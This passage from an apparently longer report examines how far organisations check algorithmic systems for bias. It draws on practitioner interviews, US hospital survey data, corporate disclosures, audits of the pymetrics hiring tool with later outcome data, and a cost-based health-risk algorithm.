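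Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' worked examples. Only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a particular fairness measure or sensitive attribute. But participants knew they needed help, and several wanted to consult teachers, lawyers or the people who had collected the data. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal or regulatory experts in a fairness issue.

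The exercise was artificial because participants worked alone on unfamiliar data with little time. They might have been more careful with a product they knew. But when the researchers raised this, participants said they would look for shortcuts at work too, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution. A company that installs a toolkit without giving anyone time to learn it could end up with a fairness report that uses a measure taken from someone else's example.

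### Deadlines and rewards

People usually find time for work that their managers give them credit for, although they often blame missing checks on a lack of time. Most interviewees in the 2019 study said their organisations did not generally reward them for work on fairness, and they often did it on their own initiative and in their own time. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all".

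The later survey of toolkit users suggests that many organisations still had no settled procedure. Of 31 respondents, 5 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it did not, and 11 were unsure. Those who were unsure were presumably not following one. Deng and colleagues linked this to earlier research, including interviews and workshops by Madaio and colleagues, that described practitioners working under time pressure with little training in fairness.

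Practitioners made the same complaint in more recent interviews. For the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine American practitioners with at least three years' experience of building, deploying or governing AI. A consultant said that businesses had an incentive to move fast, so "ethical vetting slows things down and becomes secondary to delivery timelines". A data scientist said that people could point out a bias and still have to deliver the product.

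Some of these practitioners had grown tired of raising the subject. An AI architect described repeated meetings that ended with performance targets and deadlines. Others had heard colleagues dismiss their concerns as impractical or unprofitable. Women and members of racial minorities reported a heavier burden because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone the team had left out, and one participant described becoming "the conscience in the room".

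Under this arrangement, checking depends on a particular person continuing to ask for it. If the one engineer at the hiring vendor who asks about women's selection rates changes jobs, nobody else may ask. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described a more durable arrangement, in which the team had made ethical reviews part of its ordinary development process. Malone-Gawu treats this as an exception and reports no measurements of whether the reviews made the team's products fairer.

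Participants also wanted regular audits after release, with people affected by the system among the reviewers. One developer argued that auditing a model should be as routine as testing its security. The 2019 interviewees had made nearly the same comparison, saying their teams looked for security risks but waited for complaints about fairness.

### What leaders control

Engineers can propose a check, but other people usually decide whether it happens. In the toolkit survey, 22 of 24 respondents said demand from stakeholders, such as managers or customers, was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. One said testing would depend on whether superiors raised a concern. Leaders therefore have an easy way to increase checking, since many engineers may do it if someone senior asks.

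Money is harder to get. Eleven respondents said their organisation would provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness concern, and ten said it would not. Another said staff would ask for more time and budget if there was a significant issue, but this does not account for the cost of finding the issue. Managers who pay only to fix known problems will rarely pay for monitoring to find others.

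Interviewees talked much more about deadlines than about who could have moved them. Those who mentioned launch pressure were mostly describing decisions made above them, and the studies contain few accounts of those decisions from the executives who set the dates. It is therefore hard to tell whether an executive heard about a possible bias and chose to launch anyway, or never heard about it.

The interviews support the claim that engineers seldom gain in performance reviews from working on fairness, but they give little information about how companies judge the engineers' managers. If a product manager's bonus depends on the launch date, an engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking the manager to risk that bonus. None of the studies establishes how common such bonuses are.

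Exhaustion was the clearest harm that Malone-Gawu's participants described for staff who raise problems. Speaking up sometimes had an effect, as it did for the engineer in Widder and Nafus's interviews who had watched the videos of garment workers. Neither study included enough such cases to estimate how often employers listen, ignore the warning or punish the person who gave it.

Leaders may also hesitate for reasons other than cost, such as doubt about what the results ought to look like. Holstein and colleagues heard from a technical director who did not want models to repeat the past, but questioned being in a position to "define the future for society". A manager at a search company described an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly white men. When the team tested ways to change this, many users objected because they expected search results to reflect the world and thought it unethical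 for the company to manipulate them.

Engineers and leaders may also need different evidence. Several participants in the toolkit study wanted charts they could show to people outside engineering, and one said that, from a business point of view, a visual dashboard was more helpful than a notebook of code. A survey respondent complained that the toolkits' measures were too complicated to explain to business stakeholders. The supermarket chain's managers might not know what to do with a difference in false negative rates, but they would probably understand that the tool had advanced 20 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women.

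### Alarms with no clear owner

The division of work becomes more complicated once a product is in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 94 sources on how organisations monitor systems after release, including eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720. It covers all kinds of monitoring, including computing speed and data quality as well as bias.

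It found that software now does much of the detecting and alerting when something changes. People still choose most of what to measure, investigate the causes and decide what to do. Thirty sources reported organisational or skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities and teams that worked separately, but only ten offered any help with them. The only problem reported more often, by 31 sources, was tracing a fault to the part of the system that caused it.

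These two problems make each other worse. Suppose the hiring vendor's software sends an alert that women's selection rate has fallen. The cause might be the vendor's latest model, the chain's new application form or a manager's decision to raise the threshold. Until somebody finds out which, each team has reason to think another should investigate, and there may be nobody with the authority to look at all three.

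By contrast, only four sources reported that organisations neglected to monitor fairness and ethics, while 17 offered tools or methods for it. These figures may mean that few of the people writing about monitoring had thought about fairness at all, which is at least as likely as the problem being nearly solved. Naveed and colleagues list barriers to adoption among the problems that remain unsolved even where tools are available.

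The counts also measure what people write about, which may differ from what goes wrong. Of the 94 sources, 39 were websites for monitoring tools, and companies have a reason to describe the problems their products solve. Studies of practitioners supplied about a third of the mentions of challenges. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use.

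The finding about unclear ownership is more persuasive than it would be from the raw count alone, because selling software is not an obvious way to fix the problem. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who may change its settings. For a bias monitor at the supermarket chain, those people would also have to include someone at the vendor.

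### How far to trust these accounts

People who agree to talk about unfair products are probably not typical. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had received critical press coverage, and asked contacts at more than 30 companies to pass on the invitation. Contacts often declined because they feared leaks to the press or the loss of trade secrets, and some did not trust researchers. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated to improve fairness, in which case ordinary teams may check for bias even less than the teams interviewed.

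Recruiting from teams that had received bad publicity would also tend to produce stories about problems found too late. The survey did not target such teams, so its 51% figure is better evidence than the interviews that late discovery was common. But the survey reached people through personal contacts and online groups, and it is now seven years old. The other interview studies described here add little about how teams first learn of a bias, so this finding depends heavily on one paper.

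The later samples are much smaller. Of the 41 people who answered the invitation to the toolkit study, 11 finished it. Malone-Gawu set out to interview at least twelve people and stopped at nine, having heard no new themes after the seventh interview. But participants had recommended trusted colleagues, who may have thought alike. Even in a random sample of nine, a view held by one practitioner in ten would be absent 39% of the time. The thesis also gives its sample size inconsistently, with ten participants listed in its table and eleven mentioned in one passage.

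Engineers have a reason to blame deadlines and managers instead of their own choices. The toolkit study partly avoids this problem because the researchers watched people work. An engineer who deletes the column for sex and believes this makes the model fair would have no reason to mention it as a mistake. The researchers therefore found a cause of failure that interviews alone might have missed, and that a later deadline would not necessarily have fixed.

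Senior executives could confirm or correct what engineers say about them, but researchers have heard from few executives. The 2019 study included a chief executive and chief technology officers, but it arranged its findings by topic, so readers cannot compare their answers with the engineers'. Malone-Gawu acknowledges having few participants in senior governance or compliance roles, and six of the ten people in the thesis's table were founders or consultants. Malone-Gawu also sought people who audited AI systems, but the table lists nobody with the job title of auditor. Auditors could say whether clients limit what they examine or ignore what they find, which engineers may never learn.

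Despite these differences, practitioners in 2019, 2022 and 2025 all described working under time pressure without a settled process for fairness. In both 2019 and 2025, they said the work often depended on committed individuals whose employers gave them little credit. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies are not fully independent. Holstein also co-wrote the toolkit study, and Malone-Gawu cites the 2019 paper, so the later researchers may have asked about problems they already expected to find.

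The practitioners may well be right about what stops them from checking, but none of these researchers compared otherwise similar teams with different deadlines, budgets or bonuses. A company therefore can't learn from these interviews how much more checking its engineers would do with another month, or whether it would do better to spend the money on a manager whose job was to ask for the results.

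## How many organisations say they check after release

The best survey of how many teams skip checks covers US hospitals. The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, sends hospitals a questionnaire about information technology every year, and since 2023 it has asked how they check their predictive models. These models estimate, for example, which inpatients may develop sepsis or which outpatients will miss an appointment.

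### What US hospitals reported

In 2023, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% evaluated them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). The figure for bias was 74% in 2024, but most of this apparent rise comes from a change in counting method.

The AHA asked what share of their models hospitals had evaluated using data from their own hospital or health system. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The 44% had checked all or most of their models for bias, but the 74% had checked at least a few. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give both measures for both years:

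| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked accuracy, at least a few | 80% | 82% |
| Checked bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Checked bias, at least a few | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored after release, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored after release, at least a few | not asked | 79% |

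The share of hospitals checking most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points, while the share checking any rose by one. Hospitals that already checked a few models seem to have started checking more of them, and hardly any seem to have begun checking for the first time, though the same hospitals may not have answered in both years. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost identical figures, but it uses the same two surveys, so it is not independent confirmation.

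These percentages are shares of hospitals, not of models. A hospital that checks only three of its 20 models for bias is included in the 74%, even if those three predict missed appointments and the other 17 guide treatment.

In 2024, only about 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models for bias, while 21% answered "don't know". The respondent was usually the chief information officer, and someone else in the hospital may have known. But if the executive in charge of technology can't say whether anyone has checked, they probably don't see the results regularly.

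The AHA did not ask directly whether hospitals check for bias after release. Its question about bias did not specify when the check took place, so a single test on past patients before the model went live would count. Its 2024 question about monitoring did not mention bias, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy could truthfully answer yes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) comes closest to combining the two. Among 1,752 hospitals using predictive models, 46.7% did all three kinds of check for most or all models, and 52.9% checked that many for bias. The share that did both bias checks and monitoring for most or all models must therefore lie between those two figures. Even in these hospitals, the monitoring may not have covered bias.

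The 2024 results are also ageing. The AHA surveyed hospitals again in 2025, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the answers to study which hospitals use AI and who developed it, but not how they evaluate it. It found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI, which produces text or images, built into their patient-record systems. Everson and colleagues had put this at 31.5% a year earlier. The 2024 figures on checking cover only predictive models, not these newer tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire has separate questions about generative AI. It also defines monitoring as covering "accuracy, bias or impact", so a hospital that monitors only accuracy can still answer yes.

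### Which hospitals check less

Chang and colleagues also broke down the answers by type of hospital. These are the shares that checked all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 45% | 60% | 61% |
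| Government-owned | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 81% |

Hospitals in larger systems improved by 16 points in a year, while independent hospitals barely changed. The gap between the two groups nearly doubled, from 16 points to 31.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds. Suppose such a hospital uses a model on 600 patients a year, 30 of them from a minority group, and the model flags 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The hospital would need six to seven years of records for an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and it might well replace the model before then. A system with 20 similar hospitals could pool their records and have enough data in about four months. A small hospital may therefore learn very little from checking for bias on its own, and it may be reasonable for it not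 to check. Its patients still need someone with more data to do so.

In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive models had some from the company that supplied their patient-record system, 52% had some from another outside developer, and 50% had built some themselves. McDill reports that in 2023 better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check for accuracy and bias than those using outside developers' models. Paige Nong, who led that research, warned that hospitals with fewer resources were buying models "off the shelf" that might have been designed for very different patients. That risk gives these hospitals more reason to check the models locally, although they are less able to do so.

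Hospitals that buy models may check less because of staffing rather than the purchase itself, since a hospital that can afford data scientists to build models can also ask them to test the results. For-profit hospitals also don't fit the idea that buying causes less checking. The share with self-built models fell from 83% to 43% in a year, but the share checking most of their models for bias hardly changed. Hospitals in a chain may all follow one central office's policy, though, so a few companies could account for much of this result.

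Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals might skip evaluation for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These reasons are plausible, but the AHA did not ask hospitals for their reasons.

Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of this increase may reflect a change in who answered the survey. If any of the increase is real, it is a serious obstacle to repairing bias, because a hospital that doesn't know who developed its model can't ask the developer to correct it.

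A study by Everson and colleagues suggests that hospitals adopt generative AI when a supplier makes it easy to install, whether or not they are well prepared to check it. The study compared hospitals already using generative AI with those planning to start within a year. Among these, hospitals with predictive models from their record-system supplier were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be using it already than those whose models came only from elsewhere. Hospitals that did all three kinds of check were 12.1 points less likely to be using it already than hospitals that did one. The study can't establish cause, and some careful hospitals may have wanted more evidence before adopting.

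### Three-quarters named several groups as accountable

In 2024 the AHA also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating models, and let them tick every answer that applied. Chang and colleagues found that 74% named more than one person or group. A committee for predictive models was the most common answer, at 66%, followed by department leaders at 60%. Only 3% ticked "none of the above".

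Chang and colleagues compared this arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check quantitative models. If each group has a different job, one may catch a mistake that another misses. If nobody has assigned the jobs, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that mistakes may go uncaught because each group expects another to check.

The survey can't show how hospitals divide this work, because two hospitals with different practices could tick the same two boxes. In one, a committee might approve each model and a department head might review its results every three months. In the other, the committee and the department head might each assume that the other was reviewing the results.

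Chang and colleagues did not report whether hospitals that named more groups checked more of their models. Even if those hospitals did check more, the committees might not be the reason, because large hospitals probably have both more committees and more analysts. A fair test would be to compare hospitals of similar size and wealth, and ask each who did its last check and who received the results.

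The answers show that naming someone as accountable doesn't ensure that a hospital's leaders know whether its models have been checked for bias. 21% of hospitals didn't know, and only 3% named nobody as accountable, so at least 18% must have named someone without knowing. This assumes that nearly the same hospitals answered both questions.

Commercial surveys have found worse results. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that 33% of hospitals surveyed by Black Book, a market research firm, were unclear whether their IT, quality or compliance teams owned AI governance. This could be consistent with the AHA survey, since a hospital that hasn't decided which group is responsible may name three. But Black Book also urged hospitals to move two to three percentage points of their budgets into AI governance, and a finding of widespread disorder helps to justify that advice. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use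 is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reported that 18% of health systems had mature AI programmes, based on a survey by a healthcare finance association and a market research firm. Respondents can interpret "mature" very differently, and neither survey is a good basis for estimating how many hospitals check for bias.

### Companies in other sectors

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, gives the broadest count outside hospitals, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It used a language model to search annual reports, policies and other public documents for signs of particular practices. The model recorded a practice only if a document stated it clearly, and analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.

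Of nearly 3,000 companies, only 9% said they had controls to reduce bias, and 2% of those, about five companies, mentioned a third-party audit. 40% reported that their board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 15.4% said they could trace the ethical effects of their systems to a responsible person or organisation.

The researchers acknowledge that a company's silence does not prove it has done nothing. A company may audit its hiring software and keep the results private, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. Other companies may publish a commitment that their staff ignore. The 9% figure is the share of companies that advertise bias controls, and the share that use them could be higher or lower.

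In the same analysis, 2.7% of companies reported having a registry of their AI models. This matters for the hospital survey too, because a hospital without a complete list of its models can't easily know whether it has checked "most" of them.

The research firm Fifth Quadrant asked Australian organisations more directly about systems in use. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes an online self-assessment, built for the 2025 edition of its Responsible AI Index, that nearly 250 organisations completed. Only 20% said they had robust processes to detect unintended consequences, changes in performance and new risks in live systems. Another 34% planned to start monitoring for changes in performance. More organisations had a committee for AI risk or governance (45%) than reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias (32%).

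These organisations chose to take part, so they may be more interested in responsible AI than most. Fifth Quadrant argues that they are typical because they scored 44 out of 100 on average, against 43 in its main index, but two samples with the same average can still differ in how many organisations monitor live systems. Fifth Quadrant also sells research and advice on responsible AI, although its figures are less flattering than one might expect from a self-assessment.

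The share of American hospitals that monitor most of their models, 58%, is nearly three times the share of Australian organisations that claimed "robust processes". Hospitals could count any evaluation after release, so the gap doesn't show how much more careful they are. Comparisons within each survey are more useful. Committees are more common than checks on bias in both the corporate disclosures and the Australian answers. Setting up a committee takes little time, while measuring results means paying someone to do it continually.

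### What a "yes" leaves unknown

Suppose two hospitals both report that they have checked all their models for bias. One compares missed sepsis cases between Black and white patients every three months and adjusts the model when it finds a gap. The other compared false alarms between patients with and without diabetes once, two years ago, and filed the result. Both reports are correct, because the AHA's example of a bias check is whether false positive rates are similar across "races, conditions, or other factors".

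The result of a bias check can depend as much on the measure used as on the groups compared. One widely used health-risk algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but underestimated how ill the Black patients were. A hospital that compared only predicted and actual costs could have reported that the algorithm passed its bias check.

The hospital survey also didn't cover what happened after a check. A hospital that found a large gap, told its supplier and received no reply would still count as having checked. So would a hospital that found no gap because it had too few patients to detect one.

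The national figure is also uncertain because only 51% of eligible hospitals answered in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to the answers of similar hospitals, but this can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no checks to report. If non-responding hospitals were half as likely as the others to check most of their models for bias, the national figure would be about 43% instead of 57%.

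The existing form could include better questions. On the 2026 questionnaire, hospitals already report whether they routinely use certain tools, such as an algorithm for detecting sepsis early. For each tool, they could also report when they last compared results between groups, which groups and measure they used, and what they changed afterwards. A chief information officer would find it harder to answer those questions from a general impression and would probably have to ask whoever did the check.

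## What outcome data from systems in use have shown

Surveys can show how many organisations say they check for bias, but researchers need records of a system's decisions about real people to learn what those checks would find. Companies rarely share these records. The hiring vendor pymetrics is an exception. One team of researchers examined how it tested its models before release, and another later examined millions of the recommendations those models had made to employers.

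### A hiring tool that passed its audit

People who apply to a pymetrics client play online games designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. At least 50 of the client's current employees play the same games, and a model learns to distinguish them from other players in pymetrics's database. The model then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles that of the employees.

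Before releasing a model, the company checked it against the four-fifths rule on a test set, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial and gender group. If the model failed, data scientists looked for another that passed. If they found none, they did not release a model.

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) checked whether pymetrics did this. The company paid for the audit in full before it saw the findings, through a grant to the auditors' university. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they had no material role in the audit's methods or results. Birhane and colleagues would call this an internal audit because the auditors had a contract with the company.

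The auditors received the code for seven completed models but the data for only one, and spent most of their time on that one. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also fed the system manipulated employee data, but could not produce a biased model that the test failed to flag. The software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing a model without running the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

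The company passed the audit, with qualifications. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not audit the company's checks on live models, which their paper describes as continuous in one passage and annual in another.

This last omission matters because the auditors could not confirm that the past players resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They worried less about this partly because pymetrics said it tested live models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they had not examined those checks.

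An employer could easily have missed that the 2020 audit of pymetrics covered only the testing done before a model assessed any applicants. The full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), confirmed that the company's process produced models that conformed to the four-fifths rule, and the company planned to give the report to its clients. In a later white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests that a new car undergoes before anyone drives it, which is a fair description of the 2020 audit.

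### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened once employers used hiring models. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company that supplied the data did so voluntarily and could not veto the findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, and the ratios for the other groups were higher. The paper's tables give a lower figure for Black applicants, 0.839, which appears to be an average across positions. Both figures pass the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

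The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant in a z-test. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction so that no more than 5% of flagged results were expected to be false alarms.

| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions (after correction) |
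|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received nearly 40,000 applications from them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of those applications would have advanced. This implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the pooled data. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320 more recommendations and an average gap of about 25 points.

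*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a Stanford HAI summary by the researchers, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and 31% is the share of applicants.

Adverse impact by sex alone was much less common, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of this increase may be statistical, because the highest rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones. Still, the 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine these combinations.

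### How much the missing data could matter

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount adverse impact, and the sample sizes support this. The average position had about 365 applications from people known to be white and 89 from people known to be Black. If the models recommended 58% of white applicants for such a position and the true ratio was exactly 0.8, the z-test would find the gap only about half the time, even before the correction. But people who state their race may perform differently in the games from those who don't, so the true ratio for a particular job could be higher or lower than the measured one.

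The analysis for Black applicants left out more than half of the 1,746 positions because they had too few people of known race. The 82 flagged positions are 10.6% of those analysed but less than 5% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the excluded positions would have been flagged with complete records.

The study also applied an American rule to applicants worldwide. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country. Some of the flagged positions may therefore fall outside US employment law, though a gap of 29 points would warrant an explanation in any country.

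The researchers knew whom the models recommended, but not whom employers interviewed or hired. They assumed that an employer would probably reject anyone the model did not recommend, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,400 applications on average. They also had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models recommended good employees or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Their results could help someone bring a discrimination claim, but would not settle whether the employer had a lawful justification.

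### How pooling hides a gap

A small invented example shows how a tool can pass overall and still fail for a particular job. Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Group Y's rate divided by group X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

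In job A, group Y's impact ratio is 0.70 and the gap is statistically significant (*z* = 2.1). When an auditor pools the jobs, group Y's advantage in job B cancels out most of its disadvantage in job A. The advantage in job B does not help the people from group Y who wanted job A, particularly if job A pays more.

Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose one job has an acceptance rate of 60% for both groups and another has a rate of 20% for both. If 80 of 100 people from group X apply for the easier job and 80 of 100 from group Y apply for the harder one, with the rest applying for the other job, group X's overall rate is 52% and group Y's is 28%. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1. So the pooled 0.90 for Black applicants may reflect which jobs people applied for as well as how the models scored them.

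Even sorting the positions by occupation did not reveal the problem. Bommasani and colleagues found a ratio below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, although one in six of the positions analysed had adverse impact against them.

Pooling is defensible because a single job may have too few applicants for a useful test. A vendor could avoid the worst of this trade-off by publishing the pooled ratio along with the number of positions that failed and the number too small to test. An employer would have learned much more from those last two figures for pymetrics than from the pooled ratio. Pooling also affects legal audits, because New York City's guidance on hiring tools appears to allow it.

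### Why the models passed before release

The two studies are compatible, because one examined how the company tested its models and the other examined the models' recommendations. But if every model had to pass the four-fifths rule before release, it is unclear why so many positions later failed it.

Chance is unlikely to be the main reason, since the test sets were large. A different cut-off is also unlikely to be the reason, because the 2026 study used roughly the same cut-off as one of the two the company tested. A more plausible reason is distribution shift, meaning that the people who applied for a particular job differed from the past players in the test set. Black applicants for a finance job in London may play the games differently from Black players in general, and the white applicants they compete with may also differ from white players in general.

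Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that the games may pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by asking people to pop balloons, and people who have experienced poverty may have learned to avoid risks. Bana added that the models are trained on each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. These are guesses, and Bana said that the paper contains no causal evidence. The guesses may explain where a gap came from, but they don't explain why the test before release missed it.

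The company's checks on live models should have caught at least some of these gaps. The data don't show whether pymetrics noticed the gaps in any of the 82 positions, or whether it replaced the models. It might have missed them by pooling the results, or it might have found some but acted only after many people had applied.

The agreement covering the research gave the company a chance to respond before publication. If the findings were negative, the company could begin repairs and have the paper describe them, but the paper describes no repairs. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

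Each employer could also have counted how many applicants from each group the tool recommended for its own jobs, if it had recorded their race. Bana had the impression that companies often do not know what their screening tools do to the pool of applicants, and said buyers tend to accept an audit's result without question. If so, the 2020 audit may have made some employers less likely to check for themselves, although the auditors had stated its limits clearly.

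### Rejected by every employer

Some harms are visible only to the vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each model had independently rejected applicants at the overall average rate of 42%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. That 4% is only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

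Part of the reason is how the system worked. The company reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a second application could be scored on the old results. Also, 42 models each served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both, probably without knowing why.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which produced usable results for 939 people. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But a person would have to apply to about 25 suitable positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

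For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were close to what independent decisions would produce, so the researchers suggest that repeated rejection may be a distinctive result of relying on one vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment used applications designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in how appealing they are. Someone poorly suited to office work might be turned down by ten unconnected recruiters. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor.

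An employer cannot tell from its own records that some people are rejected everywhere they apply, because it sees only its own applicants. A bias audit could also miss this, because the people rejected may not share a protected attribute. The vendor can link applications across employers, but its clients have little reason to pay it to do so.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A routine test at the right level would have revealed the gap at pymetrics, but most routine tests would have missed the bias in the health-risk algorithm mentioned earlier, however often anyone ran them.

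In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that health systems in the United States were using to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had unequal access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

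An invented example shows which tests could detect this. Suppose a year's care costs $2,500 per chronic condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients, because Black patients receive less treatment. An algorithm predicts these costs perfectly, and a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. White patients therefore qualify with four conditions, but Black patients need five. Of 100 white patients, 10 have at least four conditions. Of 100 Black patients, 18 have at least four, and 10 of those 18 have at least five.

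| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted cost | $0 | $0 |
| Share selected for extra help | 10% | 10% |
| High-cost patients missed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conditions needed to qualify | 4 | 5 |
| Patients with four or more conditions missed | 0 of 10 | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The algorithm's bias appears only when an auditor compares how ill the patients are. The algorithm passes every comparison of costs and selection rates, and it also passes a false-negative test if the auditor defines a mistake as missing an expensive patient.

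A developer with past records of both costs and illnesses could have found this bias before selling the algorithm by comparing the two, but someone would first have had to doubt that cost was a good stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that, by some measures of predictive accuracy, cost seemed an effective stand-in. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, so the choice of what to predict had wide effects.

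Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an organisation has chosen the algorithm's objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why any stand-in represents the real goal. This record would take little work and would have drawn attention to the use of cost as a stand-in for illness. But a manager could truthfully have written that cost data were accurate and easy to obtain, and the auditor would still have needed data on illness to test whether cost represented it.

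The same question applies to hiring. The pymetrics models recommend applicants who resemble an employer's current staff, as a stand-in for applicants who would do the job well. The 2020 auditors did not examine whether the games measured abilities that mattered at work, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data to test this. An audit can therefore show that the models recommend two groups equally often without showing whether the people recommended from either group would do the job well.

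### Did public audits improve face-analysis software?

Some of the best-known evidence that public audits lead organisations to fix bias comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

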